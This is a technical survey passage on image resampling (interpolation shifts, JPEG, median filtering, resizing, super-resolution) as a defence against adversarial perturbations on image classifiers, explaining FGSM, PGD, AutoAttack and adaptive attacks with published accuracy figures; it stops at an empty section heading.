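# Image Resampling as a Defence Against Adversarial Perturbations

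## Adversarial perturbations, attackers and image resampling

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns one label, such as "cat", "lorry" or "stop sign", from a fixed list. In the early 2010s researchers found that they could make such a network return a wrong label by changing the pixels slightly, often too slightly for a person to see. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial perturbation as the difference between the original picture and the altered one, which is called an adversarial example. An adversarial perturbation differs from ordinary noise because the attacker computes it to cause a wrong label.

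Among the many kinds of defence that followed, one family changes the image and leaves the network as it is. These defences rebuild the image from new sampling positions, much as photo software does when it rotates or enlarges a picture, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. How well this works depends heavily on what the attacker knows about the defence, so this section covers attackers and measurements before resampling.

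### What the attacker may change

Write x for the clean image, y for its correct label, F for the classifier and δ for the perturbation. The attacker wants F(x + δ) ≠ y. Experiments put a limit ε on the size of δ, since without one the attacker could simply paste in a different picture. The usual limit uses the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single colour value:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δₖ| ≤ ε

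An ordinary digital image stores each pixel's red, green and blue values as whole numbers from 0 to 255. The most common limit for CIFAR-10, a test collection of 32 × 32 pixel photographs in ten classes, is ε = 8/255, which lets the attacker change each value by at most 8, about 3% of the range. If a pixel has red 200, green 90 and blue 3, the attacker can set red anywhere from 192 to 208, green from 82 to 98, and blue from 0 to 11, since a value cannot fall below 0. The same limit applies to every other pixel, and the attacker can change each one independently. Papers that scale colours from 0 to 1 often write the limit as 0.031, as *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) does.

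Attackers outside a laboratory do not have to limit the size of their perturbations. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that such a limit matches real threats poorly. They keep it because it makes robustness measurable and a classifier that fails against small bounded changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

### How attackers find a perturbation

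*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains why a 3% change can be enough, using only a weighted sum, the basic operation inside a neural network. If the network computes w·x, adding a perturbation δ to the input x adds w·δ to the sum. An attacker who can change each input by at most ε sets δₖ to +ε where the weight is positive and −ε where it is negative. Every term then increases the sum, which grows by ε·m·n, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute weight. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so with m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255 the sum grows by about 0.96, even though each input contributes only about 0.0003 on average. Random noise of the same size has very little effect because its positive and negative contributions cancel on average. The attack works because the perturbation's signs match those of the weights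 at each position, and resampling defences try to disrupt this match.

Deep networks are not linear, but the gradient serves as a local substitute for the weights. The loss L measures how wrong the classifier's answer is, and the gradient of L with respect to the image gives, for each colour value, the direction in which a small change makes the answer worse. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper, takes one full-sized step in that direction:

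x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(x, y))

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and his co-authors made one network misclassify 89.4% of the test images this way. They used an ε of 0.25, which is large for pixel values that range from 0 to 1.

FGSM relies on the slope at the clean image holding all the way to the edge of the allowed range, which it may not. Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) set out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, measures the slope again after every small step. The attacker starts at a random point within the limit, takes a step of size α, clips any colour value that has moved too far, and repeats:

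xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(xₜ, y)) )

where Π stands for the clipping. PGD has aged well: *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack.

PGD can still fail if its step size is wrong, or if the classifier is so confident that the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) therefore introduced AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that need no manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. One of these maximises the ordinary cross-entropy loss, and the other targets nine wrong classes in turn, using a loss whose gradient does not vanish when the classifier is confident. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change that moves the image into another class. The fourth,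 Square Attack, uses no gradients and instead queries the classifier up to 5,000 times. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published classifiers, it cut the robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences and said explicitly that it was not the ultimate attack.

### Two accuracies, and what the attacker knows

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked test images that the classifier labels correctly with the defence in place. Any defence that alters its input may lower clean accuracy, because it alters unattacked images too. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly.

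Measured robust accuracy depends on how thoroughly a defence is attacked, as well as on the defence itself. An attack is a search that can miss a perturbation that exists, so the measured figure is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-tested nine defences that clean the input or adjust the network while it is in use, and found that all nine papers had overstated their results. All the tests used CIFAR-10, and all but one used a perturbation limit of 8/255. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a reported 69.71% to 33.7%, and another's fell from 51.02% to 3.7%.

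Much of the gap comes from what the attacker knows. The classic division is between a white-box attacker, who has the network's architecture and weights, and a black-box attacker, who can at most send in images and observe the answers. A defence placed in front of the classifier is a second component that the attacker may or may not know about. If f is the classifier and g is the defence, the whole system computes f(g(x)), in the notation of Athalye and colleagues. An oblivious attack computes δ against f alone, and the attacker may know every weight of f without knowing that g exists.

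An adaptive attack takes g into account. If g has no usable gradient, the attacker can run g on the forward pass and use the gradient of a simpler function on the backward pass (BPDA). If g is random, the attacker can average gradients over many draws (EOT). The most direct adaptive attack is an end-to-end attack, which treats f(g(x)) as one network and differentiates through all of it. Athalye and colleagues observe that this is often enough to defeat the defence when g is smooth.

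The same defence can look excellent or worthless depending on which of these attacks the evaluator runs. DISCO and IRAD, which later sections examine closely, are both examples. DISCO (Ho and Vasconcelos, 2022) rebuilds the image with a small network that returns a colour for any position. IRAD adds a second network that chooses the positions. In *IRAD*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2023) tested both defences in front of a CIFAR-10 classifier that, undefended, scores 94.77% on clean images and 0% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

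| Defence | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, oblivious AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, adaptive attack with BPDA | Robust accuracy, end-to-end AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 89.25% | 85.63% | 22.60% | 0% |
| IRAD | 91.70% | 89.72% | 74.32% | 0% |

The zeros come from the same defences that appear to nearly solve the problem in the oblivious column, and the difference is the attacker's method of getting past them.

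A defence should be judged against attackers who know about it, in line with Kerckhoffs' principle in security engineering, which is to assume that the enemy knows the design. Carlini and colleagues apply this principle here, arguing that holding off an attacker who is unaware of the defence is a bare minimum and gives no reason to expect the defence to hold against anyone else. Even a defence that has passed adaptive tests may fail. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen published defences they examined, although the inventors of nearly all of them had run adaptive tests. They recommend attacking the entire defence, including preprocessing, whenever possible.

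The figure measured against an oblivious attacker, who does not know about the defence, has some value where the defence can realistically be kept secret. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) reports on a 2017 contest in which teams submitted attacks and defences against one another. A denoiser in front of the classifier won the defence track. The paper also notes that defences of this type fail once the attacker knows about them.

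### Cleaning the picture or retraining the classifier

DISCO and IRAD are both forms of purification: they process the input to remove a perturbation before a fixed classifier sees it. The main alternative, adversarial training, changes the classifier itself. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights. The inner part is an attack, which PGD carries out, and the outer part trains the network on whatever the attack finds. Their CIFAR-10 network reached 46% accuracy against PGD. That is modest, but it has held up better than most such results. Athalye and colleagues fully circumvented six of the nine defences in their case study, but they measured 47% for this one and did not refute its inventors' claims.

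Adversarial training requires a new training run with an attack inside every step, and it hardens the network mainly against the kind of perturbation it trained on. Purification avoids the retraining. An operator can put the same purifier in front of several classifiers, and the clean-up can in principle be independent of any particular attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) notes that adversarial training has to fix an attack in advance, while purifiers built on diffusion models (image generators that work by removing noise) learn without adversarial examples. Not every purifier has this advantage. Cao and colleagues, for example, trained IRAD on pairs of clean and PGD-attacked images.

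Purification also leaves the classifier f as vulnerable as before. Any perturbation that fools f will still do so if it reaches f, so all the protection has to come from g.

### Resampling in two steps

Resampling is one way to build g. It begins with reconstruction, which turns the grid of pixels into a continuous image φ, a function that returns a colour for any position, including positions between pixels. Sampling then reads φ at a chosen set of positions and writes the colours into a new grid. In the formulation of Cao and colleagues, G is the table of ordinary pixel positions, so that G[i,j] is simply row i, column j. Let Δ be the shift map, a table of the same size that holds a displacement for each pixel. The output is

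output[i,j] = φ( G[i,j] + Δ[i,j] )

A defence designer can choose φ, or Δ, or both.

A patch of four grey values shows the two classic choices of φ. Let the top row be 80 and 112 and the bottom row 144 and 208, and let the shift map move the top-left pixel's reading point a quarter of a pixel down and a quarter to the right. Bilinear interpolation averages the four neighbours, with more weight on the nearer ones. The weights are 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 for the 80, 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 each for the 112 and the 144, and 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 for the 208:

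0.5625 × 80 + 0.1875 × 112 + 0.1875 × 144 + 0.0625 × 208 = 45 + 21 + 27 + 13 = 106

Nearest-neighbour interpolation copies the closest pixel and returns 80. With a shift of zero, both methods return 80 and leave the whole image unchanged, including the perturbation, so interpolation gives no protection unless the reading points move.

If an attacker adds +8 and −8 to the top row and −8 and +8 to the bottom row, the nearest-neighbour result becomes 88, which carries the full change. The bilinear result becomes 108, which carries only 2 of the 8 steps. If the attacker instead adds +8 to all four pixels, the bilinear result is 114, which carries the full change. Averaging weakens a perturbation that alternates from pixel to pixel, but not a smooth one. Real perturbations contain some of each. Kurakin and colleagues remark in their competition report that perturbations look like fine-grained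 noise to people but often keep a significant coarse component after blurring.

### The second photograph

Cao and colleagues motivate resampling with an analogy to photography. Two photographs of the same scene differ in many details because the hand moves and the light shifts, but the objects in them stay the same. If an attacker fits a perturbation to the pixel grid of the first photograph, it won't be fitted to the second. On this view, resampling imitates the second photograph in software.

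Experiments with printed pictures give the idea some support. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial images that the classifier labels correctly after a transformation. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed attacked pictures of stop signs, photographed the prints and ran a detector on the photographs. The destruction rate for perturbations from an iterative attack was 32% at 0.5 metres and 86% at 1.5 metres.

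This is weaker evidence than the 86% suggests. At the longer distance the detector found only 28% of the clean printed signs, so there was little left to destroy. When the team attacked a classifier with the fast sign method, the destruction rate instead fell with distance, from 70% at half a metre to 22% at a metre and a half. They thought this was probably because those perturbations were coarser and more visible from afar. The 2016 team had already found that a large fraction of printed adversarial images still fooled the classifier when photographed with a phone, even though the attack made no allowance for the camera.

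Attackers can also design perturbations to survive changes to the image. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced Expectation Over Transformation (EOT), an algorithm that optimises a perturbation over a distribution of transformations. It produced images that stay adversarial under noise, distortion and affine transformations such as rotation and scaling, as well as physical objects that fool a classifier from varying viewpoints. Rotating or scaling a digital image requires resampling, so the result is directly relevant to any defence that relies on resampling.

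A more basic objection is that resampling a file is unlike taking a second photograph of the scene. A second photograph contains none of an attacker's changes to the file because the camera records new light from the scene, whereas a digital resampler receives only the attacked file. The resampler's nearest physical counterpart is a photograph of a print of the attacked picture, which the printing experiments tested with mixed results. Cao and colleagues acknowledge part of this when they note that a single view permits only simulated two-dimensional transformations.

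For the two classic interpolation methods the objection takes an exact form. With a fixed shift map, each output pixel is a weighted sum of input pixels, so resampling R is linear:

R(x + δ) = R(x) + R(δ)

The classifier receives the resampled picture plus the resampled perturbation. An oblivious attacker chose δ without regard to R, so R(δ) may well be harmless. An attacker who knows R can search for a δ that causes a misclassification after resampling, and the only change PGD needs for this is to compute the gradient through R.

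A learned reconstruction is nonlinear and can replace an implausible patch of pixels with a plausible one, because its training provides information about what clean pictures usually look like. Its output still depends only on the attacked pixels and on weights that a white-box attacker also has.

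## What fixed interpolation removes and what it costs

The simplest resampling defence shifts the whole image sideways by a small fixed distance. Because this operation is linear, it is easy to calculate how much of the image and the perturbation remains afterwards.

### The blur inside a fractional shift

Take a single row of pixels x and read it a fraction a of a pixel further to the right. In one dimension, bilinear interpolation mixes each pixel with its right-hand neighbour:

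output[k] = (1 − a) · x[k] + a · x[k+1]

How much this changes the row depends on how quickly the colours vary along it. Any row of pixels is a sum of waves. The frequency ω of a wave is the angle by which it advances from one pixel to the next: ω = 0 is a constant, and ω = π, the highest frequency a pixel grid can hold, is a pattern that changes sign at every pixel. In the wave x[k] = e^(iωk), each pixel's right-hand neighbour equals the pixel times e^(iω), so interpolation multiplies the whole wave by H(ω) = (1 − a) + a·e^(iω). The square of this factor's size is the squared frequency response:

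|H(ω)|² = (1 − a)² + a² + 2a(1 − a) cos ω = 1 − 2a(1 − a)(1 − cos ω)

Any shift leaves a constant row unchanged, because 1 − cos 0 = 0. The fastest pattern, which alternates from one pixel to the next, keeps a fraction |1 − 2a| of its amplitude, which is half at a shift of a = 0.25 pixels and zero at a = 0.5. At a = 1 every pattern keeps its full amplitude, because a whole-pixel shift only moves the row. A shift of 1.5 pixels therefore blurs the row exactly as much as a shift of 0.5.

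In an image, the factors for rows and columns multiply. At an offset of half a pixel in both directions, each output pixel is the plain average of a 2 × 2 block.

How much of a perturbation of size 8/255 this average removes depends on the perturbation's pattern. It removes a checkerboard of +8 and −8 completely, because every block contains two of each, and leaves a constant +8 unchanged. Patterns between these extremes are partly removed. If each sign is independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the average of four is 0 with probability 3/8, ±4 with probability 1/2 and ±8 with probability 1/8, which gives a root mean square of 4/255, half the original. Vertical stripes two pixels wide, which run +8, +8, −8, −8 along a row, become +8, 0, −8, 0.

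The same averaging also blurs the picture. A sharp edge with pixel values 50, 50, 200, 200 becomes 50, 125, 200. A bright line one pixel wide becomes two pixels wide with half the contrast. In a 32 × 32 photograph, a cat's ear or a lorry's mirror may be only a pixel or two across, so the blur removes some detail the classifier needs.

### Moving the pixels and mixing them

Real perturbations don't match any of these pure patterns, so the balance has to be measured experimentally. Cao and colleagues tested both kinds of interpolation on CIFAR-10 with two simple shift maps. One map shifts every pixel by 1.5 in both directions. The other draws two new displacements for each pixel, uniformly between 0 and 1.5. The classifier was a WideResNet-28-10, a widely used convolutional network. Robust accuracy was measured against oblivious AutoAttack at 8/255.

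| Resampling | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, oblivious AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.77% | 0% |
| Bilinear, fixed shift of 1.5 | 85.24% | 42.30% |
| Nearest neighbour, fixed shift of 1.5 | 94.68% | 0.93% |
| Bilinear, random shift per pixel | 53.81% | 30.24% |
| Nearest neighbour, random shift per pixel | 56.47% | 26.27% |

The fixed bilinear shift combines the 2 × 2 average with a one-pixel move. It lowers clean accuracy by 9.5 percentage points and corrects the classification of about four in ten attacked images.

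Nearest-neighbour sampling rounds the same shift to a whole number of pixels, so the image and the perturbation move together and otherwise barely change. Clean accuracy drops by 0.09 points and robust accuracy stays below 1%. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, so a perturbation that fools it in one place will usually fool it one pixel further along. Moving the whole sampling grid therefore adds almost no robustness, which weakens the analogy with a second photograph. Nearest-neighbour sampling reached only 0.96% robust accuracy against the same attack even when a trained network (IRAD's SampleNet) chose the shifts.

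When each pixel is shifted at random under nearest-neighbour sampling, a displacement below 0.5 rounds to 0, with probability 1/3, and a larger one rounds to 1, with probability 2/3. Each output pixel therefore copies one pixel of a 2 × 2 block: the original with probability 1/9, the right-hand or lower neighbour with probability 2/9 each, and the diagonal neighbour with probability 4/9. A checkerboard perturbation keeps its full size of 8, but its sign is reversed at each pixel with probability 4/9. The result is close to random noise, which does little harm to a classifier. This probably explains why robust accuracy rises from 0.93% to 26.27%.

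Resampling damages the picture at its edges. In a flat area, all four candidates have the same colour, so nothing changes. But if column 10 is the last dark column and column 11 the first bright one, column 10 of the output turns bright in about two-thirds of the rows and stays dark in the rest, with each row's colour chosen independently. A straight outline becomes ragged, and a line one pixel wide breaks into dots scattered over two columns. Bilinear interpolation softens the dots, but neighbouring rows still take their colours from different places. The classifier's training included no such pictures, and it gets nearly half of the clean ones wrong.

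Dividing robust accuracy by clean accuracy roughly separates the two effects. The ratio is 50% for the fixed bilinear shift, 56% for random bilinear shifts and 47% for random nearest-neighbour shifts. So among images the classifier can still recognise, the random shifts counter this attack about as well as the blur does, but they leave far fewer such images. Resizing the whole image by a random amount, which the next section covers, keeps the shifts of neighbouring pixels almost equal and avoids the ragged edges.

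### JPEG, the median filter and bit depth

Cao and colleagues tested three older alternatives to blurring against the same oblivious attack. They also tested them on ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, using a ResNet-50 classifier and a smaller perturbation limit of 4/255.

| Filter | CIFAR-10 clean | CIFAR-10 robust | ImageNet clean | ImageNet robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.77% | 0% | 76.72% | 0% |
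| JPEG | 83.66% | 50.79% | 73.28% | 33.96% |
| Median filter | 79.66% | 42.54% | 71.66% | 17.59% |
| Bit reduction | 92.66% | 1.05% | 73.74% | 1.88% |

JPEG compression cuts the image into 8 × 8 blocks, converts each block into a sum of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a fixed step, which is larger for high-frequency patterns. Weak high-frequency patterns round to zero but strong ones survive, so a sharp edge can keep most of its fine detail while faint noise of the same frequency disappears. A linear blur weakens both by the same factor. This difference is a plausible reason why JPEG beats the fixed bilinear shift by 8.5 points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 while losing only 1.6 points more clean accuracy.

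The median filter replaces each value with the middle value in a small window around it. It discards isolated outliers and keeps straight edges, but it also erases thin lines. On CIFAR-10, its robust accuracy is almost the same as the bilinear shift's, but its accuracy on clean images is 5.6 points lower.

Bit reduction rounds each colour value to a coarser scale, and it barely works. With 4 bits there are 16 levels, 17 steps apart. Adding 8 to a colour value changes nothing if both values round to the same level, and otherwise moves the result up a whole level, or 17 steps. Of every 17 consecutive starting values, 8 cross to the next level, so the average change is 17 × 8/17 = 8. Where colours are spread evenly over the scale, rounding therefore makes the perturbation noisier without reducing its average.

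Handwritten digits are a special case because most of their pixels are pure black or pure white. If an attack slightly changes a pure black pixel, bit-depth reduction usually rounds it back to black. That may be why *Evasion Attacks* (2026) found that bit-depth reduction raised accuracy from 32.47% to 46.56% on MNIST images attacked with PGD at ε = 0.15. The attack did not take the rounding into account.

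Filtering the input can also partly block attacks outside classification, again with some loss of clean accuracy. *MissClick* (2026) attacks models that take a screenshot and return the coordinates to click. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a mild Gaussian blur each reduced the attack's success substantially, to below 5% when it aimed for a specific wrong target, but both also lowered accuracy on clean screenshots. The attacker was unaware of the filters, and *MissClick* claims no robustness beyond that case.

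### Why the average of two accuracies misleads

Cao and colleagues rank defences partly by the mean of clean and robust accuracy. An undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which misclassifies every attacked image, scores 47.39 on this measure. Random bilinear shifts score lower, at 42.03, even though they restore the correct label for 30% of the attacked images. The fixed bilinear shift scores 63.77, the median filter 61.10 and JPEG 67.23.

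A plain mean gives the accuracy of a system in which half of all incoming images carry an attack. If the share is p, overall accuracy is

(1 − p) · clean accuracy + p · robust accuracy

In the results for the oblivious attack, JPEG and the fixed bilinear shift both give better overall accuracy than no defence once p exceeds about 18%. The threshold is 26% for the median filter and 58% for random bilinear shifts. If an operator expects one attacked image in a thousand, any of these defences would lower overall accuracy, though overall accuracy may be the wrong goal if the attacked image is a forged stop sign.

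The more serious problem is that the loss in clean accuracy is the same whatever the attack, while the robust accuracy is only an upper bound and can fall sharply when the attacker takes the filter into account. Under the adaptive attack described in a later section, JPEG's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls to 5.50%, and the mean of its clean and robust accuracy falls to 44.58%, below the undefended classifier's mean. It is therefore better to consider the two accuracies separately, with the attack named beside the robust one.

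### Are perturbations high-frequency noise?

Blurring makes sense as a defence if perturbations are mainly high-frequency patterns and the content that identifies an object is mainly low-frequency. This assumption is common in defence papers. The newest studies suggest that it holds for many ordinary attacks but not in general.

Two papers from early 2026 show attacks that do not depend on high-frequency patterns. *Latent Transfer Attack* searches for perturbations through the decoder of an image generator, the part that turns a compressed code into a picture, instead of changing pixels directly. Its perturbations are concentrated near zero frequency, while those from pixel attacks keep much more high-frequency content. *Same Answer, Different Representations* ran PGD at 8/255 on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and projected the perturbation into a chosen frequency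 band at every step. Across 400 samples, the attack was highly effective whether the band was low, high or unrestricted, and it succeeded on 82% of them when restricted to the high band.

The frequencies of an unrestricted attack depend on the data and the network. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) measured the spectra of PGD perturbations and found that an ordinary ImageNet classifier relied less on high frequencies than its CIFAR-10 counterpart, and quite strongly on middle ones. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) gives the best recent support for the usual belief. It removed progressively more of the high frequencies from images shown to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions. CLIP's internal features stayed stable for clean images and images with random noise, but changed abruptly for attacked images once the middle and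 high frequencies were gone.

Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Trans-defense*, also found most of the perturbation in the fine detail. They used a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a coarse copy and several bands of detail, on small images from datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10. They decided against deleting the detail because classifiers use the same bands to recognise clean images. Similarly, *Disrupting Semantic and Abstract Features for Better Adversarial Transferability* (2025) summarises earlier work reporting that networks gain accuracy from high-frequency content and that attackers can exploit this reliance.

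The choice of network matters as well. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) reports that the middle and high frequencies of adversarial examples cause the errors in convolutional networks, while the low and middle frequencies are particularly effective against transformers. It also found that as a filter lets through more of an attacked image's frequencies, accuracy first rises because image content returns, then peaks and falls because the perturbation returns too. The best amount of blur for a given attack and network must therefore remove some image content and leave some of the perturbation.

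Older studies had already cast doubt on a clean separation of perturbation from image. *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency* (2024) examined three datasets, four networks and two attacks with a finer wavelet split. The perturbations were mostly in the higher frequencies within the low-frequency band, and none of the wavelets tested could separate them completely from the image. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) found that CIFAR-10 classifiers were sensitive to both low and high frequencies, while Tiny ImageNet classifiers were sensitive mainly to low ones. *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness* (2021) concluded that adversarial examples are neither a high-frequency nor a low-frequency phenomenon.

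Cao and colleagues' filter results are consistent with this. JPEG and the median filter reduce clean accuracy much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, presumably because a filter a few pixels wide covers a smaller part of a larger image. They also restore the correct label for fewer attacked images on ImageNet, even though the perturbations there are half as large. The two classifiers differ in design, so image size may not be the whole explanation.

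An attacker who knows about a blur can use its frequency response to choose a perturbation that will survive it. For example, a wave that repeats every 16 pixels (ω = π/8) keeps 96% of its height after the half-pixel shift, even if it varies in both directions. The studies above give no evidence that harmful patterns of such low frequency would be hard to find.

### Shrinking the image

Halving an image's width and height with bilinear interpolation usually places each new pixel at the centre of a 2 × 2 block, so each new pixel is the average of the block's four pixels, and the image has a quarter as many pixels as before. Enlarging the result interpolates between those averages and blurs it further.

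*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tested this defence alongside five others. The test used FGSM to attack 500 Tiny ImageNet images, at 224 × 224 pixels, that three standard networks had all labelled correctly. The attacker did not know about the filters, and nobody retrained the networks. At the smallest perturbation, the attack fooled ResNet50 on 94.20% of the images. Shrinking the fooled images to half size and enlarging them again restored the correct label on 15.71% of them (74 of 471), compared with 29.09% for Gaussian blur and 52.23% for 4-bit rounding. Resizing restored only 5.51% for MobileNetV2, a small network for phones and cameras, and 0.40% for EfficientNetB0, another compact network.

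The study also reports that EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images fell from 100% to 73.4% after shrinking to half size and to 83.0% after shrinking to three-quarters. The selection of images guaranteed the initial 100%.

There are reasons to treat these numbers with caution. Resizing did poorly even against the smallest perturbation, which was 0.001 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about an eighth of one colour step out of 255 and some sixty times smaller than 8/255. The EfficientNetB0 results also look odd because recovery stayed near zero at every perturbation size, and a standard measure of the difference between clean and attacked images stayed constant too, which the paper attributes to the network's internal scaling. Tiny ImageNet photographs are originally 64 × 64, so the enlarged copies had little fine detail for a halving to destroy, and a loss of 26.6 points is hard to explain by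 blur alone. A fault in how the images were fed to this network seems at least as likely as a weakness in its design.

Mukta and colleagues argue that the defence would rescue even fewer images under any stronger attack, because FGSM is the weakest of the common ones. This may not hold when the attacker is unaware of the filter, since an iterative attack can produce a perturbation that fits the classifier more closely and is easier for the filter to disrupt. In *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations*, Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017) tested a smoothing filter on ImageNet against attacks made without knowledge of it. Accuracy was 31.37% under FGSM and 40.99% under its iterative version.

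Shrinking images without enlarging them again is a different proposal, because the classifier itself then works on fewer pixels. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) studied it in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*. They used bilinear interpolation to resize three image collections, two of photographs and one of AI-generated pictures, to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. For each collection and size, they trained four architectures in four different ways, which gave 192 networks. For each network, they looked for the smallest perturbation, measured by the mean squared change per colour value, that would fool it on 90% of the images it normally gets right.

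Larger images were easier to attack. From 64 to 400 pixels, the squared change needed to fool the most robust network fell by a factor of about 6 on food photographs and more than 20 on the task of identifying which image generator made a picture. The differences look smaller in colour steps out of 255. An ordinary ResNet-50 for food needed a typical change of 0.94 steps at 64 pixels and 0.33 at 400, while an adversarially trained one needed 4.5 and 1.9. Reducing the resolution helped, but adversarial training helped more. Even at its most robust size, the ordinary network could be fooled by changes too small to see.

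These figures are averages per colour value. An image 400 pixels wide has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels wide, so on the food photographs the change per value shrank even though the attacker's total squared change grew about sevenfold. This is consistent with the weighted-sum argument that many tiny contributions add up.

The team attacked each network at its own input size, so the experiment provides little evidence about an attacker who perturbs a large image without knowing that the defender will shrink it. An attacker who expects the shrinking can easily get around it by copying each value of a perturbation for the small image onto the matching block of the large one, because block averaging then recovers the small perturbation intact. The defender gains the somewhat greater robustness of a low-resolution network, but typically with lower clean accuracy.

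### Super-resolution as a repair

Shrinking and blurring remove detail, so another defence tries to put detail back with a super-resolution network. Such networks learn from pairs of small and large photographs to enlarge an image and add plausible fine texture. In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, Mustafa and colleagues (2019) first weakened the perturbation with wavelet denoising and then enlarged the image with one of these networks. They reasoned that an attack pushes an image away from the set of natural-looking pictures and that the network maps it back.

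When the team tested the two steps separately, denoising helped somewhat and super-resolution produced most of the gain. They also tried enlarging images by ordinary interpolation and found it surprisingly effective, though only to some degree. So part of the benefit came from resampling alone, without any learned texture.

In the same year, *Evaluating Robustness of Deep Image Super-Resolution against Adversarial Attacks* (2019) attacked super-resolution networks themselves and found state-of-the-art ones highly vulnerable. One of its targets, EDSR, was also among the networks that Mustafa and colleagues had used for defence. At 8/255, the attack reduced the quality of EDSR's output to 16.14 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 40 colour steps out of 255, several times the maximum input perturbation of 8 steps. A front end that can amplify perturbations is a poor candidate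 for removing them once the attacker can compute gradients through it.

In the same paper, plain interpolation protected the super-resolution network. Shrinking the attacked image by one pixel and enlarging it back raised the quality to 25.01 decibels, a typical error of about 14 steps. This resize makes the reading position drift by one pixel across the image. With bilinear interpolation, the fractional shift a therefore runs from 0 to 1, and the blur is strongest where a is one half.

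Among defences against adversarial perturbations, super-resolution is now of interest mainly as a precursor to the learned representations in DISCO and IRAD, which also use a trained network to fill in colours. It is still used against backdoors, which are trigger patterns that an attacker teaches a network during training. *Lite-BD* (2026) shrinks suspicious images and restores them with a pretrained super-resolution network. Stronger shrinking stops more triggers but also causes more wrong predictions, so the paper recommends an intermediate setting.

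### Retraining the classifier on resampled images

Part of the clean-accuracy loss in all these experiments occurs because the classifier was trained on sharp images and then tested on blurrier ones. Training it on resampled images should remove that part of the loss, but it cannot restore detail lost in shrinking.

If the blur is linear, retraining the classifier on blurred images may also undo the defence. Suppose the new classifier gave every blurred image R(x) the label that the old classifier f gave the sharp image x. If this held for attacked images too, the new classifier would give R(x + δ) the same wrong label that f gives x + δ. A network that regains its accuracy by learning to use faint high frequencies will also respond to the perturbation's faint high frequencies. In practice, retraining only has to match the old labels on natural images, so this argument does not prove that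 the defence fails. It does imply that a full recovery of clean accuracy would be a reason for suspicion.

The most detailed evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, who tested five defences on ImageNet with a ResNet-50 that scores about 76% on clean images. The defences were cropping and rescaling, rounding to 3 bits, JPEG at quality 75, total variation minimisation (which keeps a random half of the pixels and fills in the smoothest image consistent with them) and quilting (which rebuilds the picture from small patches of clean photographs). The study did not include a plain bilinear shift. Training on images transformed in the same way made all five defences much more effective. Clean accuracy stayed below the baseline, at 65.41% with cropping, 66.29% with total variation minimisation and 69.66% with quilting. An ensemble of the last two reached 72.38%.

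The improvement in robustness depended heavily on which network the attacker had. When the attacker computed perturbations on the ordinary ResNet-50, the retrained network with quilting correctly labelled 64% to 66% of the attacked images across four attacks. This fell to between 31% and 40% when the attacker used the retrained network, still without knowing about the quilting. JPEG and bit reduction were weak defences in that second test, so much of their apparent gain from retraining came from the attacker using the wrong network.

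*A combination of noise and bilateral filters* (2026) tested preprocessing on CIFAR-10, applying it during both training and use. A bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives less weight to those of a different colour, so it smooths surfaces and preserves edges. Even with this training, the filter, the added noise and their combination all reduced clean accuracy, as in earlier work. The combination was the most robust but reduced clean accuracy the most. Its robust accuracy was lowest, at 30.8%, against the attack that averages gradients over many draws of the noise.

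## Random resizing and padding

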